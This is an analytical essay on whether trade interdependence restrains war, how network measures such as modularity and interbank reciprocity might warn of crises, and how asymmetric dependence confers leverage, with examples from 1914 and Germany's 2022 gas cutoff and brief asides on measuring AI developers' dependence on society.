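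Other researchers dispute the harmful effect of trade with third countries. Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun analysed 243,225 observations from the same half-century and report that openness to the whole world also promotes peace, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019). The benefit was greater for countries far apart, according to the summary of their study in the Cato Institute's *Does Trade Integration Contribute to Peace?* Ito could not reproduce the result of Martin and colleagues using trade from four years earlier, but found both effects using trade from the same year. He also reports errors in one of the variables they used to separate cause from effect, and after he corrected it, that test no longer supported their result.

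Military budgets provide some further evidence. Garfinkel and Syropoulos report that countries tend to spend less on their armed forces when trade with their rivals is cheap, and more when trade with their friends is cheap. Overall, the evidence that trade with a country discourages conflict with that country is stronger than the evidence that trade with other countries encourages it. There is a clear argument for the second effect, but it remains unproven.

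*The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025), which shares two authors with the original paper, applies a similar model to the United States and China. In the model, the risk of war depends on the two countries' combined loss from a war, and the difference between their losses determines who makes concessions. Growing trade after 1995 raised this combined loss, which made war less likely. It also made the United States more dependent on China, which weakened its bargaining position. By the model's estimate, China was making concessions worth about 0.2% of US consumption to keep the peace in the mid-1990s, and none by 2015.

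Tariffs that reduce American dependence on China would strengthen the US position but also give both countries less reason to avoid war. Once Mayer and colleagues include the risk of war, the best US tariff on Chinese goods falls from 13% to 8%. Their calculation assumes that most disputes would end peacefully. If war were already likely, the United States would have more reason to reduce its losses in advance.

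### Expected trade and the war of 1914

All these measures describe past trade. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about the trade they expect. In Fordham's (2016) summary of the book, leaders worry about future access to vital markets, and their efforts to secure it can lead to conflict. Heavy dependence would then restrain a country that expects trade to continue but could push a country towards war if it expects to be shut out.

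Economic interdependence, especially in Europe, was higher before the First World War than at any time until the 1970s, according to Russett and colleagues. Shortly before the war, the writer Norman Angell argued that interdependence had made war between great powers too costly to pursue. The war was ruinous, but the prospect of ruin did not prevent it. It was also a war between two blocs after decades of growing trade. In the model by Martin and colleagues, globalisation makes such wars less likely. One war cannot disprove a claim about probabilities, but it shows that a high level of trade does not guarantee peace.

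At first sight, Copeland's argument fits the case better. German industry relied on imported raw materials, and Britain, France and Russia controlled much of the world's supply. In Britain, Joseph Chamberlain had campaigned since 1903 for tariffs that would favour the empire over foreign countries. In September 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, approved a list of war aims that included an economic union of central Europe under German leadership.

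However, he approved that list after the fighting had started, so it is better evidence of what Germany hoped to gain than of why it went to war. Britain still had free trade in 1914. German generals also feared that Russia's army would soon be too strong to defeat, and they would have feared this with or without trade. The case supports Copeland's claim that current trade is a poor guide by itself, but it does not show that fears about future trade caused the war.

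Expectations are also hard to measure. Without a measure taken beforehand, a historian can nearly always find a leader who worried about markets before a war, and may overlook leaders who had the same worry and stayed at peace. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, suggest using geography and differences in countries' natural resources to study the effect of expectations.

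Russett and colleagues found that disputes tend to follow a decline in trade. This gives Copeland some support, since a decline may lead governments to expect further decline. But trade might also fall because companies already expect trouble and withdraw. Martin and colleagues looked for such withdrawals. Using one method, they found unusually low trade in the three years before a conflict, but using another, they found nothing. If companies do withdraw early, falling trade could be a useful warning of war even where restoring the trade would do nothing to prevent it.

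### What carries over to AI

In these studies, the prospect of losing trade restrains countries from going to war. War causes that loss more or less automatically, because ships stop sailing, borders close and buyers look elsewhere. An AI developer that behaves recklessly keeps its electricity and customers unless somebody decides to cut off the power or stop buying. Gradual disempowerment might involve no break in relations, since companies could keep trading with people while needing them less each year. The evidence on war therefore supports the idea that potential losses restrain powerful actors, but it applies to AI developers only where bad conduct would make them lose something they need.

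The argument about third countries suggests that adding customers gives an AI developer more dependency ties but may weaken the restraint that each tie provides. This changes if the customers act together, or if a government acts for them, because the developer can then no longer replace one customer with another.

An index should count alternative suppliers separately for each kind of input, rather than adding up suppliers of everything. Martin and colleagues assume that goods from different countries can partly replace one another, but the elasticity of substitution between a developer's main inputs, which measures how easily one can replace another, is low. A developer that loses its supply of chips cannot replace them with extra electricity.

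An index of developers' dependence would also face the dispute over measures. Suppose a developer buys all its processors from one company but spends most of its budget on other things. It looks wholly dependent if the index uses the supplier's share of its processor purchases, but much less dependent if the index uses the supplier's share of its total costs. Neither figure measures how much work would stop without the processors. The rule of using the less dependent side's figure is easier to adopt, at least for customers, because they usually need the developer more than it needs any one of them.

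Copeland's argument matters here because AI developers openly plan to automate work. A company that employs 5,000 people but expects to need only 500 in three years has less reason to stay on good terms with the other 4,500 than its payroll suggests. An index of dependence should therefore include investment plans and forecasts where available, as well as current staff, spending and sales.

The statistical methods will be much harder to transfer to AI developers. Countries are few, but they last a long time, keep similar records and have had enough disputes to compare. Pairing six AI developers with six outside groups and observing each pair yearly for five years would give only 180 observations. If serious conflicts were as rare as militarised disputes are between countries, researchers could expect fewer than one conflict in that sample. They would also need to agree on what counts as a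 conflict, and no equivalent of the Correlates of War scale exists for AI companies.

AI agents are even less like countries. A country remains recognisably the same from year to year, whereas a developer can copy, change or delete an agent within a day. It is unclear which of the copies would bear a loss, or whether the prospect of a loss would affect what they do.

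## Can the shape of a network give early warning of a crisis?

Most studies of trade and war examine pairs of countries. But Martin and colleagues' argument about third countries implies that the risk of war between two countries depends partly on their ties to other countries. Other researchers therefore study the whole network of ties, and some have reported changes in its shape before wars and a financial crisis. If such changes reliably precede crises, changes in the ties between AI developers and the rest of society might give a similar warning.

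### Communities and modularity

Two networks can have the same density but very different shapes. Suppose six countries, A to F, have seven trade ties. A, B and C all trade with one another, as do D, E and F, and C trades with D. If C and D stopped trading, the network would split in two. Researchers call these two groups communities, because the members of each have many ties to each other and few to outsiders.

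Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, proposed a score for the strength of communities, which researchers now call modularity. It takes the share of ties that fall inside the groups and subtracts the share one would expect if each country kept its number of ties but chose its partners at random:

Q = the sum, over all groups, of [ (ties inside the group / L) − (D / 2L)² ]

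Here L is the number of ties in the whole network, which is 7 in the example, and D is the sum of the number of ties each member of the group has. Each group has three ties inside it, and its members have 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 ties in total, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.18. The modularity is twice that, or 0.36. If the six countries instead traded in a ring, with one extra tie across the middle, the network would still have seven ties and a density of 0.47, but its modularity would be only 0.12, even with the best split into groups.

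A network can score high without having close-knit blocs. Nine countries in a chain, each trading only with the next, score 0.41 when divided into three groups of three, more than the two triangles do. *Communities and bottlenecks* (2012) reports that trees and treelike networks, which have few or no loops, generally have high modularity. Modularity can therefore rise because ties have become sparse, even if no group has become more closely connected.

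### Reciprocity and layers

Modularity in this form ignores the direction of ties. Reciprocity is the share of ties that are matched by a tie in the opposite direction. If bank A owes money to B, B owes money to A, and B also owes money to C, two of the three ties are matched, so the reciprocity is 0.67. Unlike density, reciprocity distinguishes mutual from one-way dependence. But it too ignores size, so it counts a debt of €1 billion as reciprocated even if the debt in the other direction is only €2 million.

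Countries also have several kinds of ties. A multilayer network puts each kind, such as trade or alliances, in its own layer. Every country appears in every layer, and researchers can look for communities that hold across all the layers.

### How far the world splits into blocs

In 1795 the philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed conditions for lasting peace. Political scientists now read them as the spread of democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations. *Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2015) combined all three into one measure of how far the world divides into blocs.

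Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha's 2014 draft, which has the same title, covers the years 1949 to 2000. For each year they built a network with three layers:

- In the democracy layer, every democracy has a tie to every other democracy, and other countries have no ties.
- In the trade layer, larger flows get more weight. Cranmer and colleagues used the logarithm of each flow, because the largest was about 110,000 times the median and would otherwise have swamped the rest.
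- In the organisations layer, the weight of a tie depends on how many organisations both countries belong to. The median was 20.

They scaled the layers so that a typical tie had the same weight in each. A computer then searched for the split into communities with the highest modularity, adding a bonus to the score each time a country was in the same community in two layers. The best split had between two and six communities, and its score was that year's "Kantian fractionalization".

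They compared this score with the conflict rate in the following year, which is the number of new violent disputes divided by the number of pairs of countries. The correlation was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. A statistical model that used the previous year's conflict and three older indicators, such as how the major powers were grouped into alliances, explained 46% of the variation in the conflict rate. Adding fractionalisation raised this to 53%. A model using only fractionalisation and the previous year's conflict explained 52%, so the older indicators added almost nothing.

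Forecasting is a harder test because the model cannot use data from the year being predicted. Cranmer and colleagues estimated their model on earlier years only, forecast the next year, and repeated this through the series. Including fractionalisation always reduced the average error. Grabmeier (2015), in *'Democratic peace' may not prevent international conflict*, reports that the published version was 13% better than the standard model at predicting conflict one year ahead, and 47% better at five and ten years. The gain may be larger over long periods because the standard model relies on last year's conflict, which predicts the next year much better than the next decade.

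The trade and organisation layers accounted for nearly all of the measure, and the results barely changed when Cranmer and colleagues left out the democracy layer. Scores based on trade alone or organisations alone did not fit as well as the combination.

### How much the forecast proves

The study can observe only one world, so it has about 50 yearly observations, and neighbouring years resemble each other. Its 52 years contain only five separate ten-year periods, which is very little evidence for a ten-year forecast.

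Both series also had long-term trends, and two trends can match closely even if neither causes the other. Part of the trend in conflict arises because Cranmer and colleagues divided the number of disputes by the number of pairs of countries. The number of countries grew from 72 to 191, so the number of pairs grew from 2,556 to 18,145. If the number of disputes had stayed the same, the rate would have fallen by 86%. Many of the new pairs were small countries far from each other, with little to fight about.

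Cranmer and colleagues checked which change came first. In the draft, past fractionalisation helped to predict conflict up to seven years later, but past conflict did not help to predict fractionalisation. This makes it less likely that conflict was splitting the world into blocs, though a third cause, such as the end of colonial empires, could still have affected both.

The definition of conflict is also broad. It includes any new dispute in which one country used violence against another, and many of these were skirmishes. A rise in the score would suggest that more disputes are coming, but not where they will happen or whether any will become a major war. The relationship is roughly a straight line, so danger doesn't suddenly begin at a particular score. The measure is more useful for long-range forecasts of how violent the world will be than for warning of a particular crisis.

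### Which ties to include

A follow-up study suggests that the choice of ties matters a great deal. *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* (Pomeroy, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2019) looked for two kinds of community among countries between 1970 and 1990. One kind was based on how similarly countries voted and spoke at the United Nations, and the other on agreements between pairs of countries about science, military procedures, raw materials, fisheries and telecommunications. The study then examined whether two countries in the same community were less likely to start a violent dispute with each other.

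Each UN community that two countries shared was associated with about 45% lower odds of a new conflict between them. Sharing a community based on cooperation agreements made no difference when Pomeroy and colleagues controlled for whether the countries were neighbours, and was associated with about 50% higher odds when they did not. The increase probably reflects geography, as they caution, because neighbours sign more agreements and also fight more. Neither result suggests that agreements prevent conflict.

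Countries that belonged to several agreement communities, and so linked them together, had about 80% higher odds of conflict. This fits poorly with the idea that links between blocs keep the peace. It does not directly contradict Cranmer and colleagues, who measured how divided the whole world was and did not examine which countries fought. One possible explanation is that governments sometimes sign agreements because they are already in a dispute and want to manage it.

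Public positions can mislead too. In 1974 Greece and Turkey voted more alike at the UN than any other two NATO members, even though Turkey invaded Cyprus that year and a fight between Greek and Turkish aircraft killed a Turkish pilot. Their speeches, in which each blamed the other, reflected the conflict much better than their votes did. Pomeroy and colleagues added speeches to their network partly for this reason.

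### Why trade might make alliances last

None of this explains why the pattern of ties would affect war. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014) models one way it could.

Jackson and Nei begin without trade. Allies can attack together or defend each other, and the stronger side wins, after allowing for any advantage defenders have. An alliance takes resources to maintain, so countries drop the ones they do not need. Jackson and Nei call a network stable if nobody can successfully attack anyone, no new alliance would make such an attack possible, and no country has an alliance it could safely drop.

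No network that contains alliances can meet all three. Suppose country A keeps its alliance with B because, without B's help, C and its allies could defeat A. Then C has a reason to offer B an alliance and a share of the spoils. If B accepts, A loses a defender and C's side becomes at least as strong as before. So an enemy can profit by breaking any alliance that a country needs for its defence. A world with no alliances can be stable, but only if even the weakest country could hold off any two others.

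Trade changes the result in two ways. Countries keep partners because trade is profitable, even when they don't need them for defence, so each country has more potential defenders. A country that conquers a trading partner also loses the trade. Jackson and Nei consider a case in which all countries are equally strong, each has d partners, and a country that attacks a partner loses more in trade than it gains. The network is stable if attackers need at least (d + 1)/(d − 1) times the defenders' strength to win. That ratio is 2 with three partners each and 1.22 with ten, so a small advantage for defenders is enough when countries have many partners.

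The historical figures broadly fit the model. The first two rows below compare 1816–1950 with the half-century that followed, and the others compare 1820–1959 with 1960–2000.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% | 95% |
| Wars per pair of countries per year | 0.00056 | 0.00005 |
| Wars per country per year | 0.012 | 0.004 |
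| Military disputes, including threats, per pair per year | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Wars per pair of countries fell to about a tenth of their earlier level, but wars per country fell only to a third. The fall is real by both measures, but the arrival of new states accounts for much of the larger one, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of countries, as it did in the data of Cranmer and colleagues.

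Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation for why wars became rare, since they appeared shortly before. Jackson and Nei reply that in their model nuclear weapons alone cannot make a network of alliances stable, however large an advantage they give. If every country had them, none would need allies and alliances would disappear. In reality alliances multiplied, and many countries without nuclear weapons have lived in peace.

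This is a good argument that nuclear weapons do not explain the alliances. It is a weaker argument that nuclear weapons did not prevent wars, because countries may keep allies for reasons the model leaves out, such as a shared ideology. The First World War is also a problem for the account, because trade was about as large a share of the world economy in 1913 as in 1973.

Their statistical tests also leave room for doubt. Nearby countries that traded more were less likely to begin a war with each other, but the result is no longer statistically significant once the test allows for repeated observations of the same pair. In *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?*, Choi (2024) tested a related theory, that a country will hesitate to attack if it trades with its target's allies, and found no effect on war.

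### The Dutch banks before 2008

A simple count of alliances shows the change after 1950. However, *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks* (Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli, 2013) reports that counting the links among Dutch banks would have revealed nothing before the financial crisis of 2008.

The study used quarterly reports by Dutch banks on what they owed one another, including loans and more complex contracts. It turned these into 44 networks, one for each quarter from 1998 to 2008, each with 91 to 102 banks. A link runs from one bank to another if the first owes the second more than €1.5 million.

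The number of banks, the number of links and the density of the network hardly changed when the crisis came, but reciprocity did. For ten years, about 26% of links were matched by a link in the opposite direction, and in 2008 this share dropped by about 40%. The drop clearly marked the crisis but came too late to warn of it.

To look for earlier signs, Squartini and colleagues compared the number of mutual links with the number that chance would produce:

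z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation

A z of 0 means the network has as many mutual links as expected by chance, and a z above 3 or below −3 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The value of z depends on which benchmark defines chance, and the paper uses more than one.

The first comparison was with random networks that had the same number of banks and the same density. Until the end of 2007, the real network had far more mutual links than these random networks. In 2008 the excess shrank abruptly, again without warning, until the real network looked almost random.

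This benchmark wrongly treats all banks as alike. If every bank borrows from every other with a probability of 5%, any two banks will owe each other money only 0.25% of the time. But two large banks that each borrow from half the market and lend to half the market will owe each other money about 25% of the time, even without any special relationship. A real network has a few such banks, so it will always have more mutual links than the benchmark predicts, and this large, constant excess can hide a smaller change.

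The second benchmark therefore kept each bank's number of lenders and borrowers and randomised only who was linked to whom. Until the end of 2004 the real network stayed close to this benchmark, with slightly more mutual links than expected. At the beginning of 2005 it started to have fewer than expected, and the gap grew until the crisis three years later.

The actual share of mutual links barely moved before 2008, so most of this drift must have come from the expected number. Changes in banks' numbers of lenders and borrowers should have produced more mutual links, but did not. Squartini and colleagues suggest a reason. A bank that wants to cancel out a contract often makes a second one in the opposite direction, which creates a mutual link if both contracts are with the same partner. In the calm years before the crisis, banks had less need to cancel contracts, and when they did, they were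 willing to deal with almost anyone. The network data cannot confirm this explanation.

They also found that from mid-2000 to the end of 2004 the network had unusually many loops in which A owed B, B owed C and C owed A, with no debts running the other way. Such loops can hide risk because each bank judges its borrower without knowing that the borrower's safety depends, through the third bank, on its own. After 2004 the loops became unusually rare.

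The loops are weaker evidence than the drift. Squartini and colleagues checked all 13 possible patterns of links among three banks against several benchmarks, so some would probably look odd by chance. They also treat both the surplus of loops and the later shortage as stages on the way to the crisis, so someone watching in 2003 would not have known which to worry about.

### Why partial data hide the signal

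Bank supervisors often know only how much each bank has lent and borrowed in total. To study the network, they estimate who lent to whom by finding the most likely arrangement that fits these totals.

Squartini and colleagues point out that this method cannot detect the drift. It reconstructs the most likely network given each bank's number of links, which is the second benchmark itself. A supervisor who tested the reconstructed network against that benchmark would find a perfect match in every quarter, including those of 2008. The warning sign was the difference between the real network and the most likely one, and the reconstruction removes that difference.

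The method would work worst just before a crisis, when supervisors would most need it, because it works best when the real network is close to the benchmark, as it would be in calm periods. An index of AI developers' dependence would have the same weakness if it used only each company's total spending and sales, because it would also need data on who supplies whom.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

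Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for warning signs that would work in almost any system. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a tipping point.

When a system recovers more slowly from disturbances, each measurement becomes more like the one before it, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The measurements also vary more widely, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In a simple model, a system keeps a fraction a of each disturbance from one week to the next, and its variance is proportional to 1/(1 − a²). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the disturbances are no larger.

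Critical slowing down is an attractive warning sign because people can use it without understanding the system in detail. But a sudden shock can cause an abrupt shift with no slowing beforehand. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviewed the research and concluded that some abrupt shifts occur without critical slowing down, and that slowing can occur without a shift.

Even where theory predicts that recovery will slow before a collapse, the slowing may be of little practical use as a warning. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) examines the collapse of honeybee colonies. In its models, a colony collapses once the death rate of foraging bees passes a critical level, and recovery slows beforehand. Simulations showed that detecting this slowing would take longer and more frequent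 records than beekeepers usually have. The expected trends appeared in real hives, but they were little help in distinguishing colonies that collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature was a slightly better guide, though still a modest one.

### False alarms

Researchers often test a warning sign by checking whether it appeared in past systems before they collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated 1,000 animal populations with random births and deaths, in constant conditions so that nothing pushed them towards a tipping point, and 266 died out by chance.

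Boettiger and Hastings found that rising variance and autocorrelation were more common among those 266 than in the simulations as a whole. A population that dies out by chance has to go through an unusual run of losses, which looks much like slow recovery. Someone who studied only the extinct populations would wrongly conclude that the signs had detected worsening conditions, when conditions had never changed.

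The fallacy in the paper's title is to confuse the probability that a sign appears before a crisis with the probability that a crisis follows the sign. Suppose a sign appears before 80% of crises but also in 20% of calm periods, and that 5 periods in 100 end in a crisis. The sign will appear before 4 of the 5 crises and in 19 of the 95 calm periods, so only 4 of its 23 appearances, or 17%, are correct warnings. A researcher who studies only the crises will see the 80% success rate and none of the 19 false alarms.

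Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of the same system to see how often the warning sign appears without a collapse. Researchers can do this with laboratory populations and even with lakes, but not with a country's banks. For the Dutch result, the nearest substitute would be to calculate the same measure for many banking systems, including those that came through 2008 without a crisis, and count how often mutual links became scarce but no crisis followed.

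## Which dependencies give one side leverage over the other?

Whether one party has leverage over another depends on what each would lose if the tie between them ended, and on what each could find to replace it. The shape of a network doesn't show this, because it shows only who has ties to whom.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962) that A's power over B is B's dependence on A. That dependence grows with how much B wants what A supplies and shrinks as B finds other ways to get it. For example, the owner of a village's only well has power over the village. If someone digs a second well, the owner loses much of that power, even if the villagers keep drawing their water from the first.

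Emerson also described how B, the weaker side, can improve its position. B can learn to want less of what A supplies, or find another supplier. B can also make A value the relationship more, or join forces with A's other partners so that A can't play them off against each other.

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), after Nazi Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours. Both sides gain from trade, but one may gain much more. Suppose a small country sends half its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 1% of the neighbour's imports. If the trade stops, the small country has to find new buyers for half its exports, while the large one has to replace 1% of its imports.

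Hirschman thought small countries were safer if they spread their trade among many partners, and he devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade is. The modern version sums the squares of each partner's share of that trade. A country with five equal partners scores 5 × 0.2² = 0.20. A country that does 80% of its trade with one partner and 5% with each of four others scores 0.65.

The size of the possible loss also limits what the stronger side can demand. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2025) point out in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* that a target will refuse any demand that would hurt it more than losing the relationship. If a supplier's withdrawal would cost a company €10 million, the supplier cannot get more than €10 million worth of money or concessions by threatening to withdraw.

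Buyers can also have leverage if the seller has few other customers. Clayton and colleagues argue that sanctions on Russian oil and gas achieved less than they might have partly because China and India were large alternative buyers.

The harm from losing a tie changes over time. In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye used "sensitivity" for the harm a country suffers before it changes its policies, and "vulnerability" for the harm it still suffers after changing them. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a rise in its price. But if only one of them can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable.

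Vulnerability matters more in a long dispute, because a country that can adjust only has to hold out until it has adjusted. But sensitivity can decide a short one. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the United States threatened to withhold support for the pound while speculators were selling it heavily, and Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from the canal. Britain might eventually have found other ways to defend the pound, but a currency can collapse in days.

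### Why the last few percent matter most

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn these ideas into a formula. It applies to a group of similar inputs that a country buys from several foreign suppliers, such as financial services. If some of the suppliers withdraw, the price of the group is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

Here w is the share of spending on the group that went to the suppliers who withdrew, and s is the elasticity of substitution between different suppliers' versions, which must be greater than 1. The "price" is what the buyer must spend to get the same benefit from the group as before. It rises even if the remaining suppliers charge the same as before, because the buyer has fewer and less suitable versions to choose from.

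The formula above follows from a standard way of combining imperfect substitutes, in which the group's price raised to the power (1 − s) is a sum with one term per supplier, each proportional to that supplier's share of spending. Removing suppliers with a combined share of w leaves 1 − w of the sum. Solving for the new price gives the formula.

Clayton and colleagues use an elasticity of 6 for goods and for services other than finance, and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The results differ enormously:

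| Share withdrawn | Share left | Price multiplied by, if s = 6 | Price multiplied by, if s = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 15% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.82 | 47 |

A supplier gains the most leverage from the last few percent of its share, because a buyer it cuts off has to rely on what other suppliers provide. When the supplier's share rises from 50% to 60%, the buyer's alternatives shrink by a fifth, but when it rises from 85% to 95%, they shrink by two-thirds. As the share approaches 100%, the supplier can demand ever higher prices.

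The same arithmetic shows how much leverage suppliers gain by acting together. Suppose three firms each supply 30% of an input with an elasticity of 1.78, and small firms supply the rest. The price rises to 1.6 times its old level if one of the three withdraws, 3.2 times if two do, and 19 times if all three do.

American leverage depends heavily on finance. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies often control more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries buy from abroad. China's leverage comes almost entirely from manufactured goods, which are easier to replace than financial services.

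### How much the whole economy loses

A 47-fold price rise sounds ruinous, but the country may produce most of its financial services at home and spend little on them overall. Clayton and colleagues allow for both. They first work out the rise in the cost of the whole sector, home and foreign suppliers together:

(1 − f + f × R^(1 − h))^(1 / (1 − h))

R is the multiplier from the first formula, f is the share of the sector's spending that goes abroad, and h is the elasticity of substitution between home and foreign versions. h is assumed to be half of s because a home product is a relatively poor substitute for foreign ones. Raising the result to the power of the sector's share of total spending gives the rise in overall costs.

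A hypothetical country devotes 5% of its spending to financial services and buys a fifth of those services abroad. If a bloc of allied countries controls 95% of the foreign supply and withdraws it, financial services cost the country about 2.5 times as much, and its total costs rise by 4.6%. Total costs rise by 2.7% if the bloc controls 85%, and by 0.9% if it controls 50%. Increasing the bloc's share from 85% to 95% therefore adds about as much leverage as increasing it from 50% to 85%. For goods with an elasticity of 6, a bloc that withdrew 95% of the foreign supply would raise total costs by only 0.4%.

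These are rises in cost, and producers' profits fall by a larger percentage. With the values that Clayton and colleagues choose, each 1% rise in costs reduces profits by about 4%.

In the magazine article *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue that an alternative supplier with even a 10% share can let a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure on it. Their example is Russia. After invading Crimea in 2014, it developed its own payment system and connected it to Chinese ones. They think this helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions had a somewhat muted effect.

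The claim is right about the direction of the effect but slightly overstates its size. In the imagined country, a fall in the bloc's control from 95% to 85% reduces the loss by about two-fifths. That is a large reduction for a small change, but the bloc keeps more than half its leverage. Russia also kept earning money from oil and gas throughout 2022, so it is hard to tell how much its payment systems helped.

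The formulas also understate how bad a real cutoff would be, because they assume that the remaining suppliers do not raise their prices and that producers have had time to rearrange their purchases. They therefore come closer to measuring vulnerability than sensitivity.

### Do governments act on unequal dependence?

Successful threats are difficult to study because the target gives in and the supplier never has to withdraw anything. In *International Power*, Liu and Yang (2025) instead look for more talks between governments, which should occur if unequal dependence gives one government something to bargain with.

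To measure how much country A depends on country B, one can take A's imports from B in each sector as a share of all A's imports, divide each share by the sector's trade elasticity, and add up the results. The elasticity is higher when goods from other countries are good substitutes. The last step is to subtract B's dependence on A, calculated the same way.

Suppose machinery from B makes up 20% of A's imports and has a trade elasticity of 2, while clothing from B makes up 10% and has an elasticity of 5. A's dependence on B is 0.20/2 + 0.10/5 = 0.12. If B's only purchase from A is timber, which makes up 4% of B's imports and has an elasticity of 4, its dependence on A is 0.01. B's power over A is the difference, 0.11. Machinery contributes five times as much to A's dependence as clothing does, although A imports only twice as much machinery.

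Liu and Yang compared this measure with records of contact between governments from 2001 to 2021, which software had extracted from news reports. The contacts include meetings, appeals for cooperation, offers to accept mediation, and threats. They report a total of 19 million events in their introduction but 6,733,036 in their description of the data, and the smaller figure is about 14 a year for the average pair of countries.

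When the gap in dependence between two countries grew by one standard deviation, contact between them rose the following year by 38.4% on average, or by 18.8% at the median. The increase held after Liu and Yang controlled for how much the two countries traded and how much they differed in economic size. The effect was stronger in sectors whose goods are hard to replace, as the theory predicts.

To check whether diplomacy was shaping trade instead of the reverse, Liu and Yang predicted each country's dependence from what it had imported before 2000 and how its suppliers' worldwide exports grew later. Neither had much to do with relations between any particular pair of countries, and the result still held.

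In the same study, unequal dependence had no clear effect on contact among the 15 countries that had joined the European Union before 2000. EU law stops members from cutting off trade with one another, so it may be that none of them can credibly threaten to exploit another's dependence. With so few countries, other explanations are possible.

The study is good evidence that governments notice unequal dependence, but it does not show that the dependent side gives way. Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without the contacts, and their main test does not distinguish the stronger country from the weaker one. A rise in meetings could mean that the dependent country was making concessions or that it was successfully negotiating to avoid them.

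### Germany without Russian gas

Measures like these rely on visible dependence, such as import shares. Germany's experience in 2022 showed how far that can differ from actual dependence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany bought about 55% of its gas from Russia, mostly through pipelines, and had no terminal of its own for importing liquefied gas by sea.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) describes the argument that followed about what a cutoff would do. In March 2022, Moll, Schularick and other economists predicted that it would reduce Germany's output by 1% to 3% in the first year. Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6% to 12%. The chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its entire economy. The government decided to keep buying the gas.

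Russia then cut off the gas anyway, reducing flows through the main pipeline to 40% in June 2022 and stopping them completely at the end of August. The German economy still grew by nearly 2% that year, although it shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter and then stagnated.

#### How Germany replaced the gas

Between July 2022 and March 2023, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its earlier consumption. Extra gas from other countries, mainly Norway, replaced 33 of those 41 percentage points. Germany also used 20% less gas than before, which left enough to put more into storage. Industry cut its use by 26%, and households and small businesses by 17%. In Emerson's terms, Germany became less dependent on Russia by finding other suppliers and reducing its own demand.

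Output in the industries that use the most energy fell by almost 20%, but this did not set off the chain reaction many people had feared, in which a shortage of gas would stop the production of glass, then of bottles, then of medicines. Other industries declined only slightly, partly because they could import what German factories had stopped making. BASF, for example, made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad, including one in the United States.

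Moll and colleagues use a simple model to show why a little flexibility helps so much. In the model, gas makes up 1% of the economy's costs, and its supply falls by 20%. If nothing can replace gas, output also falls by 20%, because a fifth of the workers and machines have no gas to work with. Output falls by only 2.7% if the elasticity of substitution between gas and everything else is 0.05, and by 0.2% if it is 1.

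This elasticity differs from the one in Clayton and colleagues' formula, which describes how easily one supplier's version of an input replaces another's. A buyer can stop depending on a supplier either by getting the same thing elsewhere or by using something else. An engineer may be right that a glass furnace cannot run without gas, but the economy can still manage by importing the glass.

The model leaves out the important danger of a recession. In a comment published with the paper, the economist James Hamilton pointed out that the model assumes all workers and machines stay in use, which rules out a recession because some would then sit idle. He nevertheless agreed that such knock-on effects turned out to be limited in Germany.

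#### How large was the loss?

The crisis hurt Germany's economy even though output stayed flat, because forecasters had expected rapid growth. Krebs (2023), in *The Energy Crisis in Germany and the Design of a Resilient Energy System*, compared the year after the invasion with forecasts made before it, and found that output was 4.3% lower and real wages were 3.4% lower than forecast. Real wages fell more in 2022 than in any other year since records began in 1950.

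Krebs's comparison probably overstates the cost of losing the gas, because it includes the invasion's other effects, such as higher interest rates and general uncertainty. But looking only at output misses part of that cost. Germany's bill for net energy imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion in 2022, which left Germans with less to spend on other things even where they produced as much as before.

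The two sides also disagree about how much luck helped Germany. Krebs argues that Germany escaped a real shortage, and much greater damage, through both government decisions and good luck. Moll and colleagues reply that mild weather explains less than 13% of the gas Germany saved in 2022, and that breakdowns at French nuclear power stations were bad luck that offset the mild weather. They calculate that even if Russian gas had stopped at the start of April, Germany's gas stores would have been about 25% full at the end of the following winter.

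Both sides had taken part in the debate they were assessing, and no one can observe how Germany would have fared without the invasion. The cutoff was expensive, especially for workers. But even Krebs's estimate is far below the worst predictions, and the country kept functioning without a supplier that had provided more than half its gas.

#### Why Germany looked more dependent than it was

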